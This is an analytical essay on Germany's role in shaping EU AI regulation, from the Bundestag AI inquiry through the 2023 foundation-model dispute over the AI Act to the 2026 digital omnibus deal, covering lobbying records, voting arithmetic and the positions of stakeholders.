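An *Enquete-Kommission* is an inquiry in which members of the Bundestag and outside experts work together on a broad subject. The parliamentary groups nominate the experts, who can vote on the report just as the politicians can. The format gives parliament expertise that doesn't come from the ministries, and it makes the experts defend their views to elected politicians. The inquiry can only make recommendations. Members who lose a vote can record their dissent.

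The inquiry on AI had 19 politicians and 19 experts. René Röspel, the Social Democrats' spokesman on the inquiry, said in SPD-Fraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (2020) that they debated, analysed and sometimes argued for two years. Their report of 28 October 2020 has about 800 pages, so Röspel and the trade unionist Lothar Schröder selected the passages they considered most important, and the consultancy INPUT Consulting published these with page references.

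Much of the work took place in six project groups. The group on the economy discussed support for start-ups, "sandboxes" where companies could try out ideas quickly, ambitious "moonshot" projects and shared pools of industrial data. According to a footnote in its summary, *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“* (2019), a minority thought the state should not support AI as such, but only AI that serves the common good. A ministry that took this view would have to consider a project's purpose before considering whether it would make German companies more competitive.

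The group on work, education and research concluded that AI was changing too fast, and its uses were too varied, for detailed legislation. In *Projektgruppe „KI und Arbeit, Bildung, Forschung“* (2020), it recommended that lawmakers set the essential conditions and enable other rule-making bodies to work out the rest. In German working life, these bodies include employers and trade unions, which settle many questions in collective agreements. The group reported that only 6% of German companies used AI in 2020.

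The other four groups dealt with the state, health, mobility and the media. None of the six had long-term risk or superintelligence as its subject. The Data Ethics Commission's priorities were similar, and none of its 75 recommendations concerns an AI system that people can no longer control. Both bodies mostly looked for harm where people already encountered algorithms, such as in shops, offices and public authorities. This was reasonable when so few companies used AI, but it meant that no official body in Germany dealt with what the catastrophic-risk camp now works on.

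The inquiry probably had less effect on the AI Act than the ethics commission did, if only because it finished so late. The European Commission's consultation on the White Paper closed in June 2020. The governing parties put their response, *Zukunftstechnologie Künstliche Intelligenz als Erfolgsfaktor für ein starkes und innovatives Europa* (2020), before the Bundestag on 8 September, seven weeks before the inquiry delivered its report. Green members had already urged the government in March to act on the inquiry's interim recommendations without waiting for it to finish, according to a question published by the Deutscher Bundestag (2020).

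Industry liked this report much better, probably in part because a broad survey of AI policy threatened companies less than a scheme with licences and live connections. Bitkom (2020) called it a mammoth work and a lasting reference.

### Models without a fixed purpose

To place a system on the pyramid, an assessor has to know what decision it influences, whose rights are at stake and how much the machine decides. For a language model, the answers depend on how it is used, since the same model might filter spam (level 1), adjust a shop's prices (level 2) or help an authority decide on welfare payments (a higher level).

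The German scheme assesses each finished application rather than the underlying model, because it places most duties on the operator of the finished system. If an assessor instead gave the model the highest risk level that any of its uses might reach, its developer might need a licence even to supply a spam filter. The operator has to assess the risks, guarantee a minimum level of quality and document the data and models. A small business that rents a model from an American company can do little of this, because it has never seen the training data.

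The ethics commission wanted assessors to look at the whole system, from the training data to the people who use it. But it treated the training data as part of one application, and had no separate duties for a company whose model ends up in thousands of applications. A fault in such a model could do a little harm in each application and a great deal in total, while every application stayed on a low level of the pyramid. The pyramid also has no obvious place for a user who asks a general assistant for help with a weapon, since nobody built the assistant for that purpose.

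Bitkom came close to seeing the difficulty in 2020. It objected that a fixed level makes little sense because developers often create an algorithm for one purpose, adapt it for another and then combine it with other software in a completely new setting. Unlike people who now want rules for models, it argued that regulators should look even more closely at the setting and less at the technology.

Neither body had much reason to foresee how widely people would use such models. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, halfway through the ethics commission's work, and opened GPT-3 to selected developers in June 2020, four months before the inquiry reported. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had the same gap. *Die Positionen der Bundesregierung in der weiteren Verhandlung zur KI-Verordnung* reprints a 2023 question in which members of the Left party pointed out that generative AI had advanced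 since the draft.

The German government nevertheless argued that year that the law should regulate applications, not technology, much as in the pyramid. The final Act kept the classes for applications and added separate duties for general-purpose models. In her 2024 talk, Wendehorst labelled these models a "generality" risk, a label absent from the pyramid.

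## Germany's position on foundation models in the AI Act negotiations

Germany argued that the AI Act should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself. This argument had its greatest effect in November 2023, when the other parties to the negotiations had almost agreed on rules for foundation models.

In late 2022 the Council proposed extending some of the duties for high-risk systems to general-purpose AI, but left the hard questions to the European Commission. The Parliament's draft of June 2023 went further. Its Article 28b would have required the developer of any foundation model to account to the authorities for reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, according to *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels.

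### The tiered draft of autumn 2023

After a trilogue on 24 October, a compromise seemed close. The Parliament gave up its plan to treat all foundation models alike, and the negotiators moved towards duties that would grow with a model's power. Spain, which held the Council presidency, put this approach into a draft on 5 November, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). Every developer would have to document what its model could and could not do and show that it complied with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to register them in a public database, assess their systemic risks and meet auditing requirements.

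The negotiators still disagreed about who would define "most powerful". The Council wanted the Commission to do so within 18 months of the law's entry into force, while the Parliament wanted the definition in the law itself. Corporate Europe Observatory cites an estimate that the upper tier would include about ten providers, among them Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon.

On 9 November, in a Council working group, Germany, France and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models. The next day the Parliament's team walked out of a technical meeting because the Spanish presidency no longer had a clear negotiating mandate, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, said in an interview the following week that when he left the room he would have put the law's chances at 0% or 10% (IAPP, *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations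 move forward under pressure*).

### The joint paper

On 18 November, Italy, France and Germany circulated a "non-paper", a document that sets out a position without formally committing anyone to it. The non-paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), argues that the risks of AI lie in its applications. It therefore accepts rules for general-purpose AI *systems*, meaning products that people can use for many purposes, but rejects "un-tested norms" for the models inside them. Meyer's *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (2023) explains that this approach would cover ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model behind it.

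For foundation models, the governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", which could follow voluntary principles agreed by the G7 countries. The mandatory part was the model card, a public description of how a model works, its capabilities and its limits, based on developers' own best practices. The governments' examples of what it could include were the number of parameters, the intended use, studies of bias and the results of red-teaming (adversarial testing).

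If a developer left an embarrassing red-teaming result out of its model card, a competitor could report the omission. A governance body could check the card, and the authority would make the suspected breach public. The EU could set up a sanctions system only after an observation period and a further analysis and impact assessment, and only if developers had repeatedly broken the transparency requirements without correcting the problem.

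A developer whose model card accurately disclosed that its model could help with a cyberattack would have met the transparency requirement. The governments also wanted the codes of conduct to protect models against abuse, but they envisaged sanctions only for breaches of transparency.

The argument for regulating applications rather than models has some merit. A hospital that uses a language model to sort emergency patients creates a risk that the model's developer may know nothing about, and rules for the developer would not remove it. But the hospital cannot inspect the model's training data or retrain the model to repair a defect. If a thousand organisations build on the same model, each would have to look for the same defect without being able to fix it.

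Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, published criticism that the proposal amounted to lofty principles without external checks or sanctions. This is slightly unfair, since the paper said a body could check the cards, though it did not require any checks. Scientists and civil society groups also protested in open letters. A Parliament official called the paper "a declaration of war", according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023).

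Voss's objection is harder to dismiss because he was not keen on regulation and had opposed a plan in the spring to class systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. In November he replied that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which the Parliament was already asking for. For most models, then, the two sides disagreed less about what developers should do than about whether those duties should be enforceable.

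### Why Berlin took this line

The economics ministry, under Robert Habeck of the Greens, and the digital ministry, under Volker Wissing of the liberal FDP, were in charge of Germany's position. The third party in the coalition was Chancellor Olaf Scholz's Social Democrats.

Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters report, quotes the ministries defending the paper in different terms. Wissing said that Europe had to regulate applications and not technology if it wanted to play in the top AI league. Franziska Brantner, Habeck's state secretary, spoke of balancing the opportunities against the need to limit the risks. These statements differ only in emphasis. The FDP's usual dislike of regulation cannot fully explain the German position, because a Green ministry took the same line. The government disagreed more sharply with German members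 of the European Parliament such as Voss, whose Christian Democrats were then in opposition in Germany.

Both ministries wanted European companies to catch up. Habeck told diplomats and industry representatives from the three countries that Europe's future competitiveness depended crucially on developing AI in Europe. Germany's hope was Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company that built its own language models. Its investors included SAP and Bosch, and it had just announced funding commitments of $500 million.

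This makes the opposition to a two-tier system puzzling, because the stricter tier would mainly have burdened Aleph Alpha's American rivals. The three governments feared that customers would trust smaller European providers less if a code bound only the large ones, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. Their concern is plausible for a company that sells to banks and public authorities, which may prefer a supplier that meets a recognised standard. A company that hopes to grow also has reason to fear stricter rules that would apply to it once it became large. Neither argument explains why the governments wanted the common standard to carry no penalties.

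### What the lobbying records show

Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, including Scholz, Habeck and Wissing, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). In August its founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the whole government as a guest at the cabinet's retreat in Meseberg. LobbyControl, a German watchdog, obtained papers in which the company insisted that the law should regulate only the use of models. In its Lobbyregister entry, the company reported spending €30,001 to €40,000 on lobbying in 2023, with the equivalent of 0.35 full-time posts.

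Corporate Europe Observatory concluded from this that lobbying by Aleph Alpha and its French counterpart Mistral AI had "tipped the scales". In a statement released by Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), Felix Duffy of LobbyControl said the German government had willingly opened its doors to Aleph Alpha.

The records support Duffy's charge better than the larger one. The company spent too little on lobbying for the size of its operation to explain a dozen high-level meetings, so the politicians must have wanted to meet it. An internal memo from the economics ministry also suggests this. In April 2023, before the meetings began, officials recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI because the media were covering the subject so widely.

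It is much less clear whether the meetings changed the government's mind. Aleph Alpha and the government made the same argument, but so did almost everyone else on their side of the debate. The digital association Bitkom had argued along similar lines in 2020, OpenAI had made the argument to the European Commission before ChatGPT appeared, and Microsoft had done so in March 2023. If the government already believed in regulating applications, Aleph Alpha would have been a convenient source of support. To show that the meetings influenced the government, critics would need a draft that changed after a meeting, or an official who gave the company's papers as the reason for the government's position. The number of meetings also means little without a count of how often the same ministers met scientists or consumer groups to discuss AI.

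Companies other than Aleph Alpha also lobbied. About 150 European companies signed an open letter warning that the Parliament's rules would burden developers of foundation models with disproportionate costs and liability. Its initiators included René Obermann, chair of the aircraft maker Airbus, and the venture investor Jeannette zu Fürstenberg. The American companies disagreed about the upper tier: in October, Microsoft wanted rules only for the most capable models, while Google asked the negotiators to reject the tier for advanced models, as the three governments later did.

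### The December compromise

The European Commission proposed a compromise on 19 November, a day after the joint paper. Its text referred to "general-purpose AI models" instead of "foundation models". All developers would have to write model cards, and models with systemic risk, initially measured by computing power, would face additional monitoring. Codes of practice would explain how to comply. The text mentioned no penalties, according to Taylor Wessing. The joint paper also included model cards, but neither text necessarily took the idea from the other, since they appeared so close together and developers already used such cards.

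The final trilogue began on 6 December and ended in a deal two days later, after about 36 hours of negotiation. The deal kept both tiers, made the duties binding and set the threshold of 10^25 operations for systemic risk. A common rule of thumb shows how high this was at the time:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 2 trillion tokens. Those figures imply about 8.4 × 10^23 training operations, roughly a twelfth of the threshold. In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory counted GPT-4 as the only system above it.

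Aleph Alpha arguably fared better than it would have under the joint paper, since the strict duties now fell on a much larger competitor. Andrulis called the text "fine" and said that "a lot of work" had improved it "on the finish line". Corporate Europe Observatory treats the quotation as evidence of successful lobbying. The quotation suggests that the company had worked for changes and liked some of them, but the government had failed to keep binding rules for models out of the law, which was its main demand.

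### Whether Germany was the swing vote

At the end of January 2024, Wissing announced that Germany would approve the Act. The ambassadors of all 27 member states endorsed it on 2 February, and ministers formally adopted it in May. No single country decided those votes. The field-building group Safe AI Germany claims that Germany was the swing vote, but this is more plausible for November 2023, when it was unclear whether enough states would block the tiered draft.

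Blocking a law takes at least four states with more than 35% of the EU's population. The shares below are calculated from official population figures for the start of 2023.

| States opposed | Share of EU population | Enough to block? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy | 47.1% | No, one state short |
| Germany, France, Italy, Malta | 47.2% | Yes |
| France, Italy, Malta, Cyprus | 28.6% | No, too few people |
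| France, Italy, Poland, Malta | 36.6% | Yes |
| Germany, France, Malta, Cyprus | 34.3% | No, too few people |

Germany, France and Italy, which wrote the joint paper, could not have blocked the law alone, but any fourth state would have been enough. Without Germany, the other two would have needed at least two more partners with a combined population of just over 30 million. Without France, they would have needed partners with about 14 million people, and without Italy, only about 4.5 million. Germany was therefore the hardest of the three to replace, though Poland and one small state could have done it.

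Most of the initiative seems to have come from France, whose mounting opposition then gained German and Italian support, according to Euractiv. On this account, Germany helped turn a French objection into something close to a veto, and could fairly be called a "swing vote" in that sense. However, the Council held no formal vote in November, and Council presidencies usually seek more than the minimum support. A veto could stop a text, but the three governments could not make the Parliament accept theirs, and without a deal there might have been no law before the European elections in June 2024.

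The same voting arithmetic applied in February. France had reservations until shortly before the vote. If Germany, France and Italy had all abstained, one more abstention would have blocked the Act.

### What Germany obtained and what it lost

| Joint paper, November 2023 | Final law | Result for Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for applications and general-purpose systems, none for models | A separate chapter of duties for models | Lost |
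| No two-tier approach | Extra duties for models with systemic risk | Lost |
| Model cards as the mandatory element | Technical documentation, and information for companies that build on the model | Obtained, with copyright duties added |
| Codes of conduct in place of legal duties | A code of practice as one way to meet legal duties | Partly obtained |
| A governance body that "could" check model cards | An AI Office that can demand information and access | Went much further than the paper |
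| No sanctions at first | Fines, starting a year after the duties | A delay only |
| European standards as a further tool | Standards that providers can follow to show compliance | Obtained |

The law also spares openly licensed models some of the documentation duties, which the joint paper had not requested.

The code survived because the Act made it only one way of meeting obligations set in law. In the joint paper, the code itself was the obligation, so a developer that ignored it would at first have risked only bad publicity. The Act also allowed the Commission to impose common rules if no adequate code was ready by August 2025, which gave industry a reason to help write one.

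It also had a reason to make the code as weak as possible. Large technology companies lobbied the Commission to weaken the code, according to research by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported in Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*.

In practice, the result for Aleph Alpha was much like what the joint paper had proposed. In slides for a June 2024 conference, Sohn (2024), who worked on legal and product questions at the company, listed the model card first among the ways to inform customers as Article 53 requires. In July 2025 the company told the AI Office that it would sign the code's chapters on transparency and copyright but not the one on systemic risk, according to *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi, 2025). By then it was moving away from building frontier models, so the upper tier it had opposed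 no longer mattered much to it.

### The Merz government and the digital omnibus

A coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats under Friedrich Merz took office in May 2025. In October it sent the EU a list of changes it wanted in the digital omnibus, the Commission's planned revision of several digital laws. According to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*, the government asked for criteria beyond computing power for the stricter tier of models. It did not ask the EU to abolish the tier. The new criteria might bring a small model with dangerous abilities under the stricter duties and exempt a large, fairly harmless one.

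Most of the requests concerned applications. The government wanted to postpone the rules for high-risk systems by a year and extend the exemption for research to tests in real-world conditions. It also wanted to give all small and medium-sized companies a concession that the Act reserves for those with fewer than ten employees. The concession only lets a company meet parts of the required quality management system in a simplified way, and the Act's other duties still apply. heise online therefore overstated the effect when it warned that the change would exempt 99% of EU companies from many of the Act's duties.

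In November 2025, digital minister Karsten Wildberger defended the delay at a summit in Berlin. According to Euronews' *France, Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (2025), he said he did not want to rule out every risk in advance and that companies should build their products first and then take their safety very seriously.

This conflicts with the 2023 joint paper, in which Berlin argued that the EU could leave models alone because it would regulate their uses. Two years later, a different government tried to postpone and loosen the rules on uses and left the rules for models largely alone. Both governments wanted to help German companies, which by 2025 mostly meant manufacturers that put AI into machines. At the Hannover industrial fair in April 2026, Merz promised to take industrial AI out of the EU rules (Edinger, *Der Kanzler und das KI-»Korsett«*, 2026).

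The fullest official account is the federal government's letter of 21 April 2026 to the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states (Bundesregierung, 2026). The government says it has pressed Brussels throughout for more ambitious changes. It wants companies in heavily regulated industries to have their AI checked under the procedures they already use for their products. It has argued for removing some uses from the high-risk list and for making clear that simple statistical methods such as linear regression are not AI under the Act.

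The manufacturers' complaint about duplicate rules had support from outside their lobby. At a briefing by the Science Media Center (2024) in January 2024, before the Act had passed, one of the invited experts had said that the Act fitted poorly with existing law on medical devices, banking and insurance.

The government also says that its changes would not lower the Act's level of protection. This is hard to reconcile with its proposal to delete the fundamental-rights impact assessment, in which public authorities and some other users of high-risk systems examine whom a system might harm before using it. The government considers the assessment required by data protection law sufficient. The two overlap, but the data protection assessment starts from the processing of personal data, while the fundamental-rights assessment covers all such rights. The government's position on this point was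 close to the European Parliament's.

A trilogue at the end of April failed over industrial AI. Negotiators reached a deal on the night of 6 to 7 May, described in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (Köver, 2026). The deal postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and policing from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, four months later than Germany had requested. The rules for AI in products such as toys and medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028. The deal limits the Act's application where product safety law already contains comparable requirements for AI, and it includes a special arrangement for machinery. The deal also bans apps that produce sexualised deepfakes of people without their consent.

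Bitkom (2026) called the deal a good signal for industrial AI but thought it should have gone further. BEUC, the European consumer federation, objected that dangerous machines would escape supervision under the AI Act. Taylor Wessing (2026) agreed that the focus for industrial AI was shifting to product safety law, and advised manufacturers to keep assessing risks by the current state of technology even before official standards exist. The extent of Germany's influence on the deal is uncertain, but the machinery arrangement gave Merz part of what he had promised in Hannover.

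At the government's digital summit on 2 November 2026, Merz said that AI was a matter of social policy and that people should be at its centre. *KI als Gesellschaftspolitik* (Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, 2026) welcomed his words but noted that civil society was barely represented at the event. *Im Takt der Wirtschaft* (Leisegang, 2026) complained that the government had again talked about growth and data use instead of how society should regulate AI.

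The data half of the omnibus was still unsettled. On 21 October the member states had agreed on a position that would make it easier to train AI on personal data (Rudl 2026, *EU-Länder einig beim Daten-Omnibus*). In its October 2025 list, Germany had been more cautious about data protection than about AI. It asked vaguely for broad exemptions for smaller companies and low-risk processing, and wanted to give competitiveness more weight in the longer term without lowering the level of protection.

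## How scientists, civil society and business answered the government in 2023

The joint paper that Germany, France and Italy circulated on 18 November 2023 drew open letters, petitions and press statements for the next three weeks. Scientists, digital-rights groups and authors wanted the law to bind the developers of foundation models. Most business associations agreed with the three governments that regulators should focus on applications. But the two sides' positions overlapped, and Aleph Alpha, the company the German government most hoped to help, had signed a proposal stricter than the government's own.

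### Scientists and digital-rights groups

In July, AlgorithmWatch and a laboratory at the University of Amsterdam held a workshop on the subject for academics and activists. AlgorithmWatch published the resulting recommendations in September as *The AI Act and General Purpose AI* (2023). Two days after the joint paper, it published an opinion piece, *Generative AI must be neither the stowaway nor the gravedigger* (2023). It called the three governments reckless for putting the whole law at risk, but spent most of the piece criticising the tiered Spanish draft, which the three governments also opposed.

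That draft reserved the stricter duties for "high-impact" models, with performance "well above the average". AlgorithmWatch objected that such terms were too imprecise to apply. A relative standard would also fail if all the leading models became dangerous at the same time, because none of them would be far above the average. AlgorithmWatch also complained that the criteria described the model and not its effects on people. A large model may be safer than a small one if its developer trains it carefully, and someone with bad intentions can do a lot of harm with an average model. The final Act's computing threshold is more precise, but it does not address this second complaint.

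AlgorithmWatch also feared that developers could escape responsibility by forbidding misuse in their terms of use and making reasonable efforts to detect it. It thought worrying about future models distracted from present harms, such as discrimination, the unchecked use of personal data and the exploitation of data workers.

In July, the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, now called interface, had taken a broader view of the risks. Its paper *Governing General Purpose AI* (Maham and Küspert 2023) sorted them into unreliability, misuse and systemic risks. The opening examples ranged from an AI-generated livestream full of hate speech to an experiment in which someone gave an AI agent the aim to "destroy humanity". These categories are useful for assessing the later joint paper, because rules for applications can deal with an unreliable model in a hospital but do much less about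 a user who misuses a general assistant directly.

On 26 November the Brussels-based AI4People Institute sent Emmanuel Macron, Giorgia Meloni and Olaf Scholz a letter, *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023). The philosopher Luciano Floridi of Yale University and the institute's president signed it, with 16 co-signatories, most of them professors. None of the professors gave a German university as their affiliation. The signatories argued that a code of conduct rewards companies that risk doing little, at the expense of those that comply. This is a good objection to the joint paper, which put off any sanctions. The signatories also expected a confusing patchwork of rules if each company or sector made its own.

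Two days later, a group of AI experts wrote only to the German government. They warned that if the law dropped foundation models, "a weakened or failed AI Act would be regarded as a historic failure" (according to Bareis, 2023, *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*). Jascha Bareis, a technology researcher in Karlsruhe, was also asking colleagues to sign a petition at foundation-models.eu. In his appeal, *Help against watering down the AI act!*, he wrote that the state should regulate such models before they enter society. The links in his article suggest that the letter and the petition were the same text. He names neither the organisers nor the signatories, so his account is evidence that experts objected, but not of how many or who they were.

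The federal and state data protection authorities also opposed self-regulation, as Table.Media reported on 30 November. They argued that legal uncertainty would unsettle citizens and companies. Unlike the signatories of the letters, these authorities enforce the law themselves and were not campaigning.

### Authors and training data

On 24 November, Netzwerk Autorenrechte, a network of 15 associations, sent Scholz, Robert Habeck and Volker Wissing an open letter on Germany's position on the planned AI regulation (*Offener Brief zur Haltung Deutschlands zur geplanten KI-Grundverordnung*). According to the letter, the network represents 16,500 authors and translators in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. The English version, *European cultural communities call for human centric and culture-friendly AI regulation #AIACT* (2023), also addressed the French and Italian leaders. As an online petition,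 it collected 4,265 supporters, 3,640 of them in Germany, where the platform's quorum was 50,000.

The authors accused the government of protecting companies that had trained their models on other people's books without permission. They wanted binding rules on transparency and liability. They also feared for their jobs and warned of disinformation, discrimination and climate damage.

Business disagreed most directly on copyright. The German AI Association, which represents more than 400 start-ups and smaller companies, pointed out that EU law already covered the matter. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive allows companies to copy works for automated analysis unless the rights holder has objected. But authors who have objected cannot tell whether a developer ignored their objection unless the developer discloses which works it used. The authors' demand for transparency is therefore sound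 even if one rejects their description of all such training as theft.

### Business associations

The business campaign had started months before the joint paper. The open letter *Künstliche Intelligenz*, from executives of about 150 European companies, appeared shortly after the Parliament adopted its draft in June 2023. The chief executive and the chairman of the German AI Association signed it, along with the heads of Siemens, Deutsche Telekom and E.ON and all three founders of Mistral AI. Antonio Krüger of DFKI and Philipp Hacker, a law professor in Frankfurt an der Oder, also signed, but nobody from Aleph Alpha did.

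The executives accepted that lawmakers should consider transparency, labels for AI-generated content and safety tests before release. But they argued that the law should only set out principles, because so little was known about the real risks and uses of generative AI. An EU-level body of experts would then work out the details in dialogue with business and keep adjusting them. A Liberal politician replied that the draft required transparency and "nothing else", according to heise online's *Business Leaders Sound the Alarm*. That reply was wrong, since developers would also have had to check for and reduce foreseeable risks, according to the same article.

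On 24 October the European AI Forum, an industry body, issued a joint statement with Aleph Alpha and two other companies, Lengoo and Nyonic. In European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), they rejected computing power as a measure of risk. They went too far in claiming that it has no correlation with a model's capabilities, and they oddly associated it with CPUs, although developers train large models mainly on GPUs. Their alternative, however, included substantial duties:

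- Every developer would document its model, including the training data, known risks and test results, carry out its own adversarial testing and cooperate with the authorities.
- A developer that published its model, the risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no further duties.
- A developer that kept its model closed would need outside testers approved by the AI Office, a system for reducing risks, and later checks by independent auditors.

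The proposal's requirement for independent auditors goes beyond Article 55 of the final Act, but developers could withhold trade secrets and still count as open, which is a large loophole. Even so, the proposal complicates the claim that Aleph Alpha's lobbying decided the German position, because less than four weeks later the government asked for less regulation than the company had publicly accepted. Aleph Alpha may have meant the proposal as a fallback, since the statement calls it a "possible middle ground" and the company was telling the government that the law should regulate only the use of models.

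The industry federation BDI and its French counterpart MEDEF wrote to the negotiators to oppose the two-tier regulation of foundation models, Table.Media reported on 17 November. Six days later the digital association Bitkom backed the three governments. In Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), its president, Ralf Wintergerst, called the tiered approach a wrong turn, arguing that a model's size is no measure of its risk and that a developer cannot foresee or fully prevent the effects of every application built on its model. AlgorithmWatch had made the same point about size three days earlier, but it concluded that the law should take account of a model's effects on society, while Bitkom concluded that the law should leave models to self-regulation.

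In a statement of 30 November, the German AI Association (2023) took a position between the camps. It agreed with the governments that the law should focus on applications, and it rejected tiers based on computing power. But it also wanted a fixed list of minimum requirements for model developers, because companies building on their models could not meet their own obligations without documentation. The association probably compromised because its members include both model developers and companies that build on their models.

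The table sets out where each group stood. A dash marks a point that the short news reports on a statement do not cover.

| Who | Model or application? | Which models? | Binding rules or codes? | Who bears the duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlgorithmWatch | Both | Not only the largest | Binding | Developer and downstream firm, each for its own part |
| AI4People Institute | Model | No distinction | Binding | Developer |
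| Petition, as described by Bareis | Model | No distinction | Binding | Developer |
| Data protection authorities | Model | – | Binding | – |
| Netzwerk Autorenrechte | Model | All generative AI | Binding | Developer |
| European AI Forum with Aleph Alpha | Model | All, with more for closed models | Binding | Developer |
| German AI Association | Mainly application | A clearly defined set | A binding minimum | Mainly downstream firm, with documentation from the developer |
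| Executives, mid-2023 | Mainly application | No distinction | Principles in law, details from an expert body | Not specified |
| Bitkom | Application | No tiers | Codes | Mainly downstream firm |
| BDI and MEDEF | – | No two tiers | – | – |

### Who pays for an undocumented model

Both sides claimed to defend small companies. Bareis wrote that the three governments would shift "all compliance and liability costs" from the biggest AI companies to the thousands of businesses and public bodies that use their models. "All" is an exaggeration, because the joint paper kept model cards, and a company selling a high-risk application would have had duties under any version of the law. The AI Act also does not settle who pays damages, which depends largely on contracts and liability law.

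Suppose a software company with 20 employees uses a rented model to rank job applicants. Recruitment is a high-risk use, so the company must document its tool and check it for bias. If the model's developer discloses nothing about the training data, the company can only look for bias by experiment, and it may miss some. If a rejected applicant sues, the company will struggle to show that it took reasonable care. The German AI Association described this problem in its statement and warned that companies would face a liability risk "that they cannot adequately manage".

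A hypothetical example shows when it makes sense to put the duty on the developer. If documenting a model costs its developer €1 million, and each customer would otherwise spend €20,000 examining it, documentation saves money overall once the model has more than 50 customers. With 1,000 customers it saves €19 million, but with 20 it costs €600,000 more than it saves. On this reasoning, the duty should depend on how many businesses use a model. The Spanish presidency had proposed something similar in October, with a tier for widely used systems defined by their number of registered users. European AI Forum and its partners objected that fixed metrics of this kind were neither practicable nor flexible.

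The business side replied that early, fixed rules would help large American companies. Compliance costs of €1 million would take up a tenth of a start-up's €10 million annual budget but would be negligible for Google. The executives predicted that innovative companies would leave Europe and investors would withdraw their money. This was a reasonable objection to the Parliament's June draft, which treated all foundation models alike. It applies much less to a tiered law that spares smaller developers the most expensive duties, but Bitkom, BDI and the German AI Association opposed the tiers as well.

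The association also explained how a lack of rules could help the same American companies. A large developer can offer to cover its customers' legal costs if its model causes trouble, which a small European developer cannot afford to do. If neither documents its model, a cautious bank will buy from the company that offers to cover those costs. Good documentation would at least let the bank judge the smaller supplier's model on its merits.

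DigitalEurope (2023), an association of the European digital industry, cited European Commission data according to which a company with 50 employees could face compliance costs of well over €300,000 for a single AI product, or more than €6,000 per employee. But this is the cost of putting a product on the market, so it is a reason to reduce the work left to the companies that build products, for example by having model developers give them better information.

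Small businesses had no common position. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents 45,000 business members, favoured regulating foundation models, according to AI4People's *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023). Davies reported in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* (2023) that more than 80% of respondents to a YouGov poll in Germany, France, Italy and Spain wanted the companies that create AI models to be liable for damages, rather than the smaller firms and users further down the chain. The poll was published by ControlAI, which was campaigning for regulation, and few people would choose to hold a small firm liable when a large one was the alternative.

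The final Act roughly follows a compromise that addresses most of the concerns on both sides, with light documentation duties for every developer and expensive duties for only a few.

### What the letters changed

The critics are unlikely to have shaped the compromise, since the European Commission proposed it on 19 November. AlgorithmWatch published its opinion piece the next day, the authors wrote on 24 November and the experts on 28 November. The Parliament did not need persuading, since Axel Voss had publicly rejected the joint paper before AI4People sent its letter, according to Meyer.

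The letters may have helped to make the three governments give way, but no dated document shows a minister changing position because of one. On 27 November the negotiators ended another technical meeting without progress on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. By 7 December, with the trilogue still running, Philipp Hacker told journalists that the Act was in better shape than anyone had expected two days before, and that there seemed to be a compromise on foundation models (transcript in Science Media Center, 2023). The governments therefore moved while critical letters were arriving in Berlin, but the deadline was also approaching, and European elections were due in June.

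Copyright is a better test, because the authors and the German AI Association wanted different things. The authors were defending a rule in the Spanish draft of 5 November that required developers to show that they complied with copyright law. On 30 November the association asked for any copyright provisions to go no further than that. The final Act also requires a public summary of the training content. The authors got more of what they wanted, although the Parliament had been pressing for transparency about training data since June.

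The dates also make it doubtful that the letter from BDI and MEDEF influenced Germany's position, because Germany opposed binding rules in the Council on 9 November, eight days before Table.Media reported the letter. The executives' letter came early enough to influence the German government. The AI Office and the code of practice also look a little like the expert body the executives had asked for, except that the duties behind the code are binding.

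The letter most likely to have influenced the government came later. On 26 January 2024 the Copyright Initiative, an alliance of 44 creators' associations with more than 140,000 members, asked the government to approve the Act at the ambassadors' meeting on 2 February. Publishers, broadcasters, the film and music industries and the German Trade Union Confederation joined the appeal. They called the compromise "the absolute minimum level of protection" but wanted no further changes. Wissing announced Germany's approval within days. The letter was well timed, had support from employers as well as unions, and made a simple request of a government that had not yet committed itself. It is still unclear whether Germany would have abstained without the letter.

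Hacker's reaction shows how hard it is to sort people into two camps. He had signed the executives' letter, but in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (Hacker, 2023) he congratulated the lawmakers "who stayed strong". He also criticised how the deal treated foundation models and open-source software. The letter's signatories had officially asked for better rules rather than none, and Hacker's positions are consistent if that was what he wanted.

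### The code of practice and the revision of the Act

Some of the participants, including LobbyControl and Aleph Alpha, stayed involved after the Act passed. LobbyControl researched lobbying over the code of practice, and Aleph Alpha agreed to sign part of the code.

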